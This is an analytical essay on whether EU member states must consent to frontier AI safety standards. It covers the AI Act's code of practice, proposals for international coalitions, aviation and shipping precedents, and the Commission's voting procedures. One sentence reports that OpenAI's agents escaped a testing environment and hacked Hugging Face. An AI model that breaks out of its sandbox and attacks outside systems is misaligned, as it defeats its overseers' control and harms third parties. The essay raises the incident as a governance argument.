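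Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the code, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. When they finished in July 2025, several members of the European Parliament complained that the final version weakened the provisions on risk assessment and mitigation and removed some on public transparency. They asked how the Commission could claim due process when it had not consulted the Parliament on these changes, while most developers had reportedly received the full text. An industry association complained instead that the code went beyond the Act. The Commission and the member states still had to endorse the code, according to Andrews, but endorsing a finished document gives governments less influence than negotiating its contents.

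*The European Union's AI Act* (Smuha and Yeung, 2025) makes the broader criticism that public authorities are two steps removed from much of the work of complying with the Act, because companies assess themselves and private standards bodies supply the technical detail. Neither the Parliament nor the member states can veto a harmonised standard, and the courts have little scope to review one. Large companies tend to dominate the committees that write these standards, and the members are mostly engineers and computer scientists, who may know little about fundamental rights. The public also has to pay to read the standards.

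Most of this criticism concerns high-risk applications, but Smuha and Yeung also object that frontier developers can evaluate their own models without an independent audit or a public licence. They doubt that self-assessment works, and cite a study that found toy recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, where manufacturers could certify their own toys, than in the United States, which required independent testing. Differences in how actively authorities looked for dangerous toys might explain part of the gap. In any case, their objection supports independent testing, which a vote in the Council would not provide.

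Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six arrangements for governing AI and rated the Act's legitimacy as "strained", the second-lowest of four grades. He thought the Act had the strongest democratic authorisation of the six, but that handing standards to technical bodies weakened it. He rated the voluntary commitments of frontier developers as "failing" because the companies define safety and judge their own performance. These are one person's ratings, as Rost acknowledges, but the comparison is useful because, if governments could not agree on a standard, developers might continue under their own policies, which have even less democratic authority than the Commission's.

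The legitimacy objection also does not obviously support seeking governments' agreement. The members of the Parliament who criticised the code wanted a bigger role for the Parliament. Smuha and Yeung mostly want more public scrutiny and independent checks. A committee of national officials could approve a standard in private without satisfying any of these critics. Governments have a stronger claim to decide on a standard if their ministers defend it in public and national parliaments can question them about it.

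### What governments have asked for

National leaders did object to the Act in 2025. In June the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called the EU's AI rules confusing and asked for a pause, complaining that they were taking effect before common technical standards existed. The late standards mainly affected high-risk systems, but pausing the whole Act would also have delayed the duties for general-purpose models, which were due to apply less than two months later.

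France and Germany were more specific. At a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin in November 2025, they called for a 12-month delay to the high-risk rules. Their clearest demand about frontier models was for a higher compute threshold, which would have changed which developers had to follow the safety duties but not the duties themselves.

The Commission treated the two parts of the Act differently. Businesses were also pressing for a delay in July 2025, but the Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule that August. By November it was proposing to delay the high-risk rules. This could mean that the Commission gives way when enough governments object, but the missing standards also gave it a practical reason to delay.

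These leaders' objections show that support for the Act had weakened. But they are poor evidence that governments opposed the Commission's role in frontier safety, because none of the leaders was asking for a vote on how developers should test their models or what level of risk was acceptable.

### Whether governments have already consented

The obvious reply to the legitimacy objection is that governments agreed to the Commission's role when they adopted the AI Act. The strength of this reply depends on exactly what they agreed to.

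Member states clearly agreed that the Commission should supervise general-purpose models. Smuha and Yeung write that both the Council and the Parliament wanted the EU to have a stronger role in enforcing the AI Act, and that the AI Office reflects this. It would be odd for governments that asked for a central supervisor to object to its supervision.

It is less clear that member states consented to particular standards. The implementing act that the Council wanted in 2022 would have given governments more control over the details, and the Commission would have had to consult and carry out a detailed impact assessment first. Governments later accepted a law that relied on a code of practice, but they could not have known what the code would contain, because drafting began in September 2024, four months after the Council's final vote.

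National parliaments also often pass laws that leave the details to a ministry or regulator, and few people think each technical rule needs another vote. But a newly elected government with a majority can normally change a national law, whereas it cannot change the AI Act alone. Majone would count this as a strength, but voters who have just elected a government to change the rules may reasonably see it as a loss of democratic control.

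I think the reply succeeds for standards that spell out duties already in the Act, such as how to run adversarial tests or how quickly to report an incident. It is weaker when the Commission has to make a choice the Act leaves open. For example, the Commission might decide that no safety measures are adequate for models above a certain level of capability, and keep all such models off the European market. It could point to its legal powers to restrict models, but the governments that voted for the Act in 2024 did not set that level.

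## The view that a coalition of states is enough

People who think a coalition is enough agree that a standard needs government backing, but not from every government. They expect that if enough countries with large markets require the same safety tests for frontier models, developers will run the tests to keep selling there, and other countries will copy the rules to keep trading. The EU already works a little like this, since a qualified majority in the Council binds the governments it outvotes. Supporters of a coalition apply the same idea to countries that share no parliament, court or binding rules on AI.

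A small group of governments could not easily set stricter AI safety standards within the EU. The treaties allow nine or more member states to pass a law that applies only among themselves, but such a law may not create barriers to trade between member states, so the group could hardly use it to keep out a model that the AI Act allows in the rest of the EU. Coalition proposals therefore mostly concern countries around the world, with the EU as one possible member.

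### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). It would set minimum standards for national regulation and certify countries, rather than companies or models, that meet them. Each government would license and inspect its own developers, and the organisation would check that the country had put the standards into law and could enforce them. The proposal does not cover AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes.

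Secrecy is an important reason for certifying countries. An international inspector who learns enough to judge a frontier model probably also learns how the developer built it, and rival governments might obtain that knowledge. Trager and colleagues therefore leave inspection to the developer's own government. But a government may go easy on its own firms, which is the problem Majone saw in national enforcement. Certification should catch lax regulators, but the organisation would have to judge how strict a regulator was without seeing everything the regulator sees.

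As an example of a standard, they suggested that countries require licences for developing models above 10^24 FLOP, for firms that train large models, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The figure for models is a tenth of the EU's compute threshold. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers, and could lose their own licences if they did.

The organisation could not punish anyone itself. Participating countries would refuse to import AI products from uncertified countries, or any goods with uncertified AI in their supply chain. They could also refuse to export advanced chips to those countries.

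Suppose a country earns 100 a year from exporting AI products, and bringing its regulation up to standard would cost it 30. It does better to stay out if certified countries buy 20 of those exports, but to join if they buy 40. Once it joins, its own market adds to the pressure on the next country. A large enough coalition can therefore grow by itself, but it can also shrink. If a member that buys half of the 40 leaves, this country would do better to leave too.

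Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a government that keeps buying from uncertified countries loses its own certificate. Governments normally have to agree to punish a country that breaks the rules, and each would prefer to leave it to others. Under this arrangement, the country would be punished unless governments agreed otherwise. But such a strict regime would probably take more political will to start, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one key market left, it could set off a chain of events that loosened or ended the regime.

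A 2022 study found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, and that those enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to succeed. This is evidence for using market access, although governments may attach trade penalties mainly to agreements they already take seriously.

Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that agreement among a few major players might be enough to start an international regime. The longer report also considers a simpler club, in which aligned countries set standards only for themselves. A club could start sooner, and its members would share information more readily because they trust each other. But countries outside it would have less reason to see its rules as legitimate or to follow them. Governments could also combine a global minimum with stricter rules among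 allies.

### Who would be in the coalition

Proposals since 2025 disagree about whether the coalition needs the United States and China, where most frontier developers are.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The two countries would initially be the only members of the coalition's Executive Council. Other countries with leverage over AI development might join later, but the proposal favours a small council because it can respond faster. Most coalition members would consent to the agreement but have no vote on the council's decisions.

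*The Closing Window* (2026) identifies two weak points in this kind of agreement. Countries must believe that others will detect and punish violations, but leaders may be unwilling to punish them. Agreement also becomes harder if AI development spreads, because it would no longer be enough for the two powers to bring in their allies.

Another option is a group of allies led by the United States. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies among its four institutions for frontier AI. At the G7 summit in France in June 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition against AI risks, according to a CNBC report cited in BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the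 US could lead one.

At the discussion BetaKit covered, one speaker argued that Canada could not insist on its terms alone and needed a coalition of "middle powers", a loose term for influential countries other than the US and China. Another speaker, who had recently visited California, said that people working on frontier models did not consider the American government a reliable, good-faith actor and wanted middle powers to help. This account is second-hand and anonymous, so it is weak evidence of how common the opinion is. Some middle-power proposals go much further and would have the coalition try to deter even the superpowers from building superintelligence.

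Governments have so far issued declarations. In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway initiated a joint statement on frontier AI, which 18 other countries and the EU supported. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, its backers asked UN members to build on existing bodies and explore a new institution that would set standards and make verification possible. Governments would also meet when AI systems crossed certain capability thresholds. The US, China and the UK did not take part. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) called the statement "just a call to action", but also a possible sign that middle powers were building the networks they need to coordinate.

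Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris call of November 2026 together with ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that the companies had promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when something goes wrong. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories acknowledge that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

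The Paris call is better evidence for the coalition view than the September statement, because a few governments got commitments directly from American developers without the US government's signature. However, Google and Meta did not sign, and BetaKit noted that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

Middle powers also have little binding law to build on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting in 19 countries and the EU, none of which hosts a frontier developer by the paper's definition. Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction required model developers by law to have their models evaluated, and almost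 none of the public bodies that evaluate AI had the power to act on what they found. The EU might therefore be the only one of the 20 with rules strong enough for Trager and colleagues' proposed organisation to certify today.

### Partial consent in aviation, shipping and health

Governments have long let international bodies write technical standards that take effect without every country's approval. Trager and colleagues used aviation and shipping as two of their models.

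The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a UN agency with 193 member countries. Under Article 90 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, its 36-member Council adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote, so 24 governments can adopt a standard for all 193. The standard takes effect within three months, or later if the Council sets a longer period, unless a majority of member countries (97) register their disapproval. Under Article 38, a government that finds a standard impracticable may depart from it but must notify ICAO of the difference, which then informs the others.

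ICAO audits countries and publishes the results, but it cannot ground a plane. National authorities enforce the standards by controlling who flies in their airspace. The Convention obliges them to recognise foreign aircraft certificates and pilot licences only if the issuing country's requirements meet ICAO's minimum. As Trager and colleagues describe, the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that country's safety oversight inadequate, and China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO standards. Governments can also react to a single event, as the UK did in 2015 when it stopped flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh after a Russian charter flight from the Egyptian resort crashed in the Sinai desert. A country can easily opt out of a standard on paper, but its airlines may lose their routes as a result.

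The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) shows why governments came to accept silence as consent. Under the 1960 version, an amendment took effect only if two thirds of the parties explicitly accepted it. Governments adopted several sets of amendments from 1966 onwards, but none received enough acceptances.

The 1974 version introduced tacit acceptance for most technical rules, under which a standard takes effect unless enough states object by a deadline. The Maritime Safety Committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopts amendments by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting. An amendment fails if more than a third of all parties object, or if the objectors hold at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Parties normally have two years to object, and always at least one.

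The tonnage rule gives extra weight to countries that register many ships. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together account for more than 40% of world tonnage, so they would need few allies to block an amendment. A similar rule for AI, with votes weighted by computing power, would probably let the United States alone block any standard.

A government that objects in time does not have to apply the amendment, but other governments can refuse to recognise its ships' certificates on that subject. The country where a ship is registered is mainly responsible for enforcing the rules, and port inspectors elsewhere can detain a ship that does not comply. The IMO audits its member states but, like ICAO, leaves enforcement to them.

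The International Health Regulations cover how countries detect, report and respond to outbreaks that may spread abroad. The World Health Assembly, where every member of the World Health Organization (WHO) has a vote, can adopt or amend them. Under the WHO's constitution, new or amended rules then bind every member that does not reject them or enter a reservation by a deadline.

The Assembly adopted amendments by consensus in June 2024. The United States rejected them in July 2025, just before the deadline for most countries, and Italy and Israel also announced rejections. The amendments took effect that September for countries that had not opted out. Governments apply the regulations themselves, and the WHO cannot punish those that don't. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments restricted travel against WHO advice.

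Countries can opt out of both international health and aviation rules, but doing so has more serious consequences in aviation. A government that rejects a health amendment may face criticism, whereas foreign authorities can ban the airlines of a government that neglects aviation safety. The voting procedure matters less here than whether other countries control something the government needs, such as access for its airlines.

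In all these cases, silence counts as consent only because governments already ratified a treaty that says so. They explicitly backed the procedure and could then stay silent about each standard. This is close to the argument that the Commission's existing mandate is enough, except that EU governments cannot opt out of the AI Act.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which combats money laundering, comes closer to a coalition that sets rules for outsiders. The G7 founded it in 1989 without a treaty. It has about 40 members but judges countries worldwide, and it publishes lists of those with weak controls. FATF expects other countries to take its findings about those on its "grey list" into account in their own risk analysis, and it calls for countermeasures against the worst offenders. National regulators and banks then apply extra checks or refuse transactions. Most of the countries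 it judges had no vote on the original standards, although nearly all have since committed to them through regional bodies. The threat works because few economies can manage without access to banks in the member countries.

### What the AI bodies can adopt

No international body for AI has a procedure like this for frontier models. As of late 2026, the main ones could do the following:

| Body or instrument | What it can produce | Whether it binds anyone |
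| --- | --- | --- |
| Council of Europe convention | Interpretations of the treaty and reviews of how countries apply it, once in force | Will bind the parties that ratify, which then decide how to apply it to companies |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Reports on the evidence, without policy prescriptions | No |
| UN global dialogue on AI governance | Discussions and summaries of them | No |
| G7 code of conduct and OECD reporting framework | Guidance for developers and published company reports | No |
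| Network of AI safety institutes | Joint tests and shared methods | No |

The Council of Europe convention comes closest to binding law. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three from Council of Europe members, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the convention still needs four ratifications, including at least three from members such as Norway, Switzerland or the UK.

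No EU member state appears on the list, because the EU signed for all of them. It needed their support to do so, since the Council must approve any treaty that the EU concludes. The treaty will then bind the member states as well as the EU's institutions.

Even if it entered into force, the convention would add little to frontier safety. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it sets no tests for dangerous capabilities. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to companies through the AI Act, so developers selling in Europe should see few new duties. The ratifying parties would meet in a Conference of the Parties. Portfolio describes this as neither a court nor a body that can impose sanctions, though it could gradually develop shared expectations.

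Signatories must already avoid undermining the treaty's purpose, but this is much weaker than a duty to comply. Portfolio reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the treaty "expressive hard law". Governments can take credit for signing a treaty that is binding in form, while the institutions meant to put it into effect have not started work.

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the global dialogue in August 2025. The panel has 40 experts and covers only non-military AI. It could help governments agree on what the risks are, which Trager and colleagues consider necessary before anyone can set minimum standards. But the General Assembly gave neither body the power to adopt such standards.

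The G7 agreed on its code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. Since February 2025 the OECD has collected companies' own accounts of how they follow it. Companies take part voluntarily, and the OECD publishes their answers without inspecting their models.

The safety institutes have the most relevant expertise. Their network began in November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members run joint tests and compare methods, so they could write much of the technical content of a standard, but their governments would still have to make the standard binding.

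Wider agreement does not seem to make these texts stronger. Golpayegani and colleagues describe UNESCO's non-binding recommendation, which 193 countries support, as the only international AI document based on consensus among all recognised countries. The AI Act needed the support of only a majority of the EU's 27 member states, and breaching it can lead to fines.

### What could do the work of airspace

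A plane has to land somewhere, and officials there can inspect it or turn it away. But a model can reach its users over the internet, and anyone with a copy of its weights can run it on their own hardware. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods.

A coalition's ban on importing goods made with uncertified AI would be especially hard to enforce. A car part designed with an uncertified model looks like any other. Forestry certifiers deal with a similar problem by tracking wood from the forest to the shop, and Trager and colleagues think digital products could carry comparable records. But a company that only asked a model for advice would leave little to track.

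**Market access.** A coalition could more easily control the sale of the models themselves. A developer that sells to hospitals or banks needs contracts and payments, which authorities can monitor. Models with public weights would be much harder to keep out.

The comparison with aviation also has a problem that better monitoring would not solve. American travellers can manage without the airlines that the Federal Aviation Administration turns away, but a coalition of middle powers that excluded uncertified models would turn away the leading suppliers, as the Commission would if it blocked a leading American model. The coalition would be more like countries with no aircraft industry refusing to buy from Boeing or Airbus.

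Developers might also comply only inside the coalition, and the Brussels effect is uncertain for the same reason. In the debate that Schwab and colleagues review, Christoph (2026) argues that developers can meet most AI rules by giving European customers extra documentation. Christoph makes a partial exception for frontier models, because those rules may eventually require changes to the model itself. Iradukunda (2025) thinks the exception already applies, since the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice concern the model. If Iradukunda is right, a fairly small coalition could change how developers test models for everyone, but only if developers want the coalition's customers enough to comply.

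Advanced chips are more like aircraft than software is, because they are physical and a few countries control their production. If those countries sold chips only to places with certified regulators, they would have something like control of airspace.

The governments involved are already organising, but around supply chains rather than safety standards. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and the UK, signed a declaration on secure supply chains for AI. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were likely to follow. The Netherlands would be a significant addition because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

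The declaration aims to protect technology and make supplies more reliable. As reported, it does not make access to chips depend on safety rules. Some of its signatories, including Australia and Singapore, had also supported the September statement on frontier AI, so they could argue for such a condition. But the United States leads the supply-chain group, and the group seems unlikely to cut off American developers against the US government's wishes. Chip controls would also not affect the chips that developers already have.

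The country where a developer is based can control a model before anyone else has access to it. In June 2026, BetaKit reported that the United States had halted the release of an Anthropic model the week before. No middle power can do this to an American developer. Schwab and colleagues describe a middle power as governing models "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax". This control over developers is the closest equivalent in frontier AI to control over airspace, and the US and China hold most of it.

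Some analysts think middle powers should accept this and pursue more modest goals. Anton Leicht, whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks it is counterproductive for middle powers to try to constrain frontier development through their own laws, and that they should instead regulate how organisations use models. Brookings similarly recommends that middle powers focus on critical and regulated uses, where security and control matter more than cost. It notes that private AI investment in the US approached $286 billion in 2025, and that no coalition of middle powers could match American or Chinese spending.

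Regulating use would protect hospitals and power grids from unreliable models, and a coalition could do it without American consent. But such rules would not address dangers that arise before a model is released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A rule about which models a European hospital may buy would not have prevented this. To try, a regulator would have needed authority over how developers test their models.

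A coalition that included the United States would have the chips, the developers and a large share of the customers, and could probably enforce a standard on most of the world. Without the United States, a coalition's main leverage would be access to its customers, and the EU would have to supply most of the binding law.

Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) at Chatham House, whom Schwab and colleagues also cite, doubt that global coordination will work soon in either form. They think it will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where governments can build on existing institutions. Shipping fits this prediction, since governments negotiated the first SOLAS convention after the *Titanic* sank in 1912. Aviation fits it less well, because governments signed the Chicago Convention in 1944 largely to set common rules ahead of the growth in civil flying they expected after the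 war.

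## What the Commission can decide without a vote of member states

Silence counts as consent under the aviation and shipping treaties. Under the AI Act, whether the Commission needs a vote of member states depends on the legal instrument it uses. Their silence helps some Commission measures take effect, makes no difference to others, and would block an amendment of the Act.

### Decisions, guidelines and the code

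The Commission depends least on member states when it acts against a single developer. Article 88 of the AI Act gives it exclusive power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, according to an overview of enforcement by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The Commission can demand documents and other information (Article 91) and evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so (Article 92). It can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). It can also fine the developer for breaking the rules, withholding information or access, or ignoring a requested measure (Article 101).

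No committee of member states votes on any of this. The AI Office has to consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model, but it may go ahead against the Board's advice. National market surveillance authorities and the scientific panel can prompt a case but cannot stop one. The authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers when they need help with their own work. The panel can raise an alert by a simple majority of its members, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act.

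A Commission decision binds only the developer it addresses. But if the Commission told one developer that its safeguards against biological misuse were inadequate and explained what would be adequate, other developers would probably treat that explanation as the standard. A few such decisions could settle much of what Article 55 leaves open. This would be slow, and developers could challenge each decision in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

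The Commission can issue guidelines under Article 96 without a vote, and these reach all developers at once. Member states can ask for an update, but the Commission decides whether one is necessary. The guidelines do not bind developers, but they bind the Commission to some extent, because EU courts expect it to follow its published guidelines or give good reasons for departing from them.

Member states have slightly more say in whether a code of practice is adequate. Under the 2024 text of Article 56 (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute), the AI Office and the AI Board both assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publish their assessment. The article has no rule for what happens if they disagree. The Commission could originally also approve a code by implementing act, which would have given member states a committee vote, but the 2026 amendment removed this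 power. The European Parliament and Council (2026) reasoned in the amendment's preamble that this approval was not strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect and do not give developers a presumption of conformity.

### Delegated acts

The Commission can amend or supplement non-essential parts of the AI Act through delegated acts. For general-purpose models, it can change the compute threshold under Article 51(3), the criteria for designating models with systemic risk under Article 52(4), and the details of technical documentation under Article 53(5) and (6). It can use delegated acts to decide which models have the safety duties in Article 55, but not to change what those duties require.

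The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the procedure. The Commission consults experts from each member state, adopts the act, and notifies the Parliament and the Council. They have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the act takes effect.

Governments need a larger majority than usual to object to a delegated act in the Council, because they would not be voting on a Commission proposal. The treaties require 72% of member states, which means 20 of the 27, with at least 65% of the population. Any eight governments can therefore prevent a Council objection by not voting for it, and fewer can do so if they represent more than 35% of the population. If the Commission lowered the compute threshold against the wishes of France and Germany, they would need at least 18 other governments to stop it in the Council. The Parliament can also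 object on its own, with the votes of 361 of its 720 members.

The Council and the Parliament can each revoke these powers at any time, by the same majorities, but delegated acts already in force would remain valid. The powers given in 2024 last five years and then renew automatically unless the Council or the Parliament opposes the renewal at least three months before the period ends, which means by around the start of May 2029.

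### Implementing acts and the examination procedure

The Commission could use an implementing act to add binding detail to the safety duties. Under Article 56(9), it may adopt common rules for applying Articles 53 and 55 only if no code of practice was ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. A code was ready by July 2025, so the Commission could now use this power only if the AI Office found that code inadequate.

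Article 41 also lets the Commission adopt "common specifications" by implementing act if it has asked for a harmonised standard and the standards bodies refuse, miss the deadline or deliver something unsuitable. Developers who do not follow these specifications must show that their own methods are at least equivalent.

Both kinds of implementing act have to go through the AI Committee. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 98 Committee Procedure* shows that the AI Act borrows the voting rules from a general EU law on how member states control the Commission, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011). Its "examination procedure" works as follows:

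1. The Commission sends the committee a draft, normally at least 14 days before the meeting. A Commission official chairs the meeting but does not vote.
2. Members can suggest changes, and the chair can amend the draft until the committee gives its opinion.
3. The committee votes by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 states with at least 65% of the population. If such a majority supports the draft, the Commission must adopt it. If such a majority opposes it, the Commission may not.
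4. If neither side has a qualified majority, the result is "no opinion". The Commission may then normally adopt the draft, but it does not have to.
5. After a negative opinion, or where an exception prevents adoption after "no opinion", the Commission can bring an amended draft back to the committee within two months. It can instead take the draft to an appeal committee within one month.
6. The appeal committee, in which member states also have one representative each, votes by the same qualified majority. A favourable opinion obliges the Commission to adopt the draft and a negative one forbids it. If there is again no opinion, the Commission may adopt the draft.

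The Commission cannot adopt a draft straight after "no opinion" in three cases. The first is when the draft concerns certain subjects, including taxation, financial services and the protection of the health or safety of humans, animals or plants. The second is when the underlying law forbids adoption without an opinion. The third is when a simple majority of member states, currently 14, opposes the draft.

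For AI rules, these exceptions matter only in the first committee. If the appeal committee also gives no opinion, the Commission may adopt the draft even if it concerns human health or a simple majority of states opposes it. Governments therefore need a qualified majority against a draft to block it permanently.

The effect of silence depends on how the committee votes. At a meeting, a government that abstains adds nothing to either side. But the chair can, where justified, ask for votes in writing, and then any member that neither objects nor explicitly abstains by the deadline counts as agreeing. Any one member can normally end the written procedure by asking for a meeting. A favourable opinion may therefore rely partly on governments that never replied and so gave no explicit backing.

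### A vote with four states against

Suppose the Commission drafts common rules requiring independent tests of every model with systemic risk. France, Germany and Italy vote against, and the other 24 states vote in favour. *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (Council of the European Union, 2025) sets the population figures for votes in 2026. By those figures, the three opponents have about 211.8 million of the EU's 452.2 million people, or 46.8%. The supporters have 53.2%, below the required 65%.

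The draft still gets a favourable opinion, because the EU treaties require a blocking minority to include at least four states. If the minority has fewer, the treaties treat the qualified majority as reached. This rule stops the three largest countries from blocking the others by themselves.

If Malta joins them, they have only 47.0% of the population, but as four states they can block a favourable opinion. A negative opinion would still need at least eleven more states and another 18% of the population. The table shows this case and others, assuming that every state that does not oppose the draft votes for it.

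| States against | Number | Share of population | Result in the AI Committee | What the Commission may do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France, Germany, Italy | 3 | 46.8% | Favourable opinion | Must adopt |
| France, Germany, Italy, Malta | 4 | 47.0% | No opinion | May adopt, unless the draft concerns human health or safety |
| The 14 least populous states | 14 | 11.6% | No opinion, with a simple majority against | May not adopt unless it goes to the appeal committee |
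| All except France, Germany, Italy and Malta | 23 | 53.0% | No opinion, with a simple majority against | May not adopt unless it goes to the appeal committee |

When the four states oppose the draft, the Commission can adopt it unchanged, drop it, or amend it and ask the committee again. Persuading any one of the four would be enough for a favourable opinion because the other three could no longer block it, so the Commission could overcome the objections of the EU's three largest economies by making a concession to Malta.

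In the last case, if governments voted the same way in the appeal committee, the 23 opponents would again represent less than 65% of the EU's population, and the Commission could lawfully adopt a rule that only four governments supported. It could do so even if those four abstained and no government voted for the rule.

The Commission would be unlikely to go this far. The Regulation requires the chair to look for solutions with the widest possible support. Its preamble also commits the Commission to avoid, as far as possible, going against a predominant position in the appeal committee on particularly sensitive subjects such as consumer health and food safety. If 23 governments also won over a large state, they could find the votes in the Council to amend the AI Act afterwards, although they would still need a Commission proposal and the Parliament's agreement.

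In other fields, the Commission has often adopted measures without a committee opinion. In 2018, the appeal committee discussed 12 drafts on health and consumer policy and gave no opinion on any of them, according to Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation. The Commission adopted 11. But these cases may be a poor guide to how it would treat AI. When a company applies to sell a product, the Commission may be legally obliged to decide whether to authorise it, even if governments cannot agree. It has no such duty to adopt common rules for frontier models, and could avoid a dispute by not adopting any.

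### Do frontier safety rules protect human health or safety?

The AI Act does not settle whether the exception for human health and safety covers rules for frontier models. This could determine whether the four opponents get a second vote.

There is a good case that a draft rule on frontier AI safety concerns the protection of human health or safety. Article 3 of the AI Act defines systemic risk partly by harm to public health and safety, and a rule on testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons plainly aims to protect human safety. The Regulation's test depends on what the draft "concerns", not on which treaty article the underlying law rests on, so the AI Act's status as a single-market law should not matter.

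The case is weaker for rules on other risks. The Regulation's list of subjects that normally require the examination procedure includes both "security and safety" and the protection of health or safety, but the exception mentions only the protection of health or safety. A rule on protecting model weights from theft could therefore count as a security measure outside the exception, even if the reason for the rule is that a thief could use the weights to hurt people. Rules on discrimination or copyright would fit the exception even less well.

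A general set of safety rules would probably fall under the exception, because it would at least partly concern human safety. The Commission could try to put cybersecurity in a separate draft to avoid a second vote, but governments might see this as an attempt to bypass them.

The AI Act could have removed the doubt by forbidding the Commission to adopt any implementing act without a committee opinion. Some EU laws do this. For example, Article 7 of a law that uses the EU's committee on the food chain and animal health forbids the Commission to adopt a draft when the committee gives no opinion. Article 98 of the AI Act has no such sentence.

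If the exception applies, it mainly delays the Commission. The Commission has one month to refer the draft to the appeal committee, which has two months to give its opinion, so the delay should be no more than about three months. Governments would also have to take a position again, usually at a more senior level, and might change their minds once the issue had become more political.

Much of the appeal committee's work has come from the exception. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission on the Working of Committees During 2013* counted 23 drafts referred to it, 21 of them on health and consumer protection. Most were referred because the first committee had given no opinion. In 2017, after disputes over products such as the weedkiller glyphosate, the Commission called this situation "particularly problematic" for politically sensitive decisions and proposed changes to the appeal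 committee. The Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)69* (2021), a report on committees in 2019, said negotiations on the proposal were continuing.

The Commission's complaint shows that the legal power to act without an opinion can be uncomfortable, because governments that abstain leave the Commission to make the decision and take the blame. A government might prefer to abstain on a strict frontier AI rule, benefit from the protection, and tell its own developers that the Commission was responsible.

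### Harmonised standards and amendments

Harmonised standards need more national votes than implementing acts, but not all of these votes come from governments. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, the Commission consults the AI Board and then asks the European standards bodies to write a standard. A committee of member states votes on the request under the examination procedure. Technical committees draft the text, and national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, vote on it. If the standard meets the request, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which gives AI systems that follow the standard a presumption of conformity.

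DIN is a private association, so its vote is not a vote by the German government. Governments approve the request for a harmonised standard but not the standard itself, which could therefore have broad support from national standards bodies without any minister having agreed to its contents. A government that thinks a standard falls short can only lodge a formal objection.

Only an amendment to the AI Act always requires governments to approve the final text by a qualified majority, so it fails if most of them stay silent. Changing the Act's safety duties, the Commission's enforcement powers or the size of fines requires such an amendment. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) used this procedure, with Article 114 as its legal basis.

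The table lists the instruments roughly in order of how much consent they need from member states.

| Instrument | Articles of the AI Act | Role of member states | If they stay silent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision against one developer | 88, 91–93, 101 | AI Board advises before an evaluation | The Commission can act |
| Guidelines | 96 | AI Board can advise, and states can ask for updates | The Commission can issue them |
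| Finding that a code is adequate | 56(6) | AI Board takes part in the assessment | No rule on disagreement or silence |
| Delegated act | 51(3), 52(4), 53(5)–(6), 97 | Experts advise, and the Council can object with 20 states and 65% of the population | The act takes effect unless the Parliament objects |
| Implementing act | 41, 56(9), 98 | AI Committee votes by qualified majority | At a meeting, usually "no opinion"; in writing, silence counts as agreement |
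| Harmonised standard | 40 | A committee votes on the request, and national standards bodies vote on the text | Once the request is approved, governments' silence does not stop the standard |
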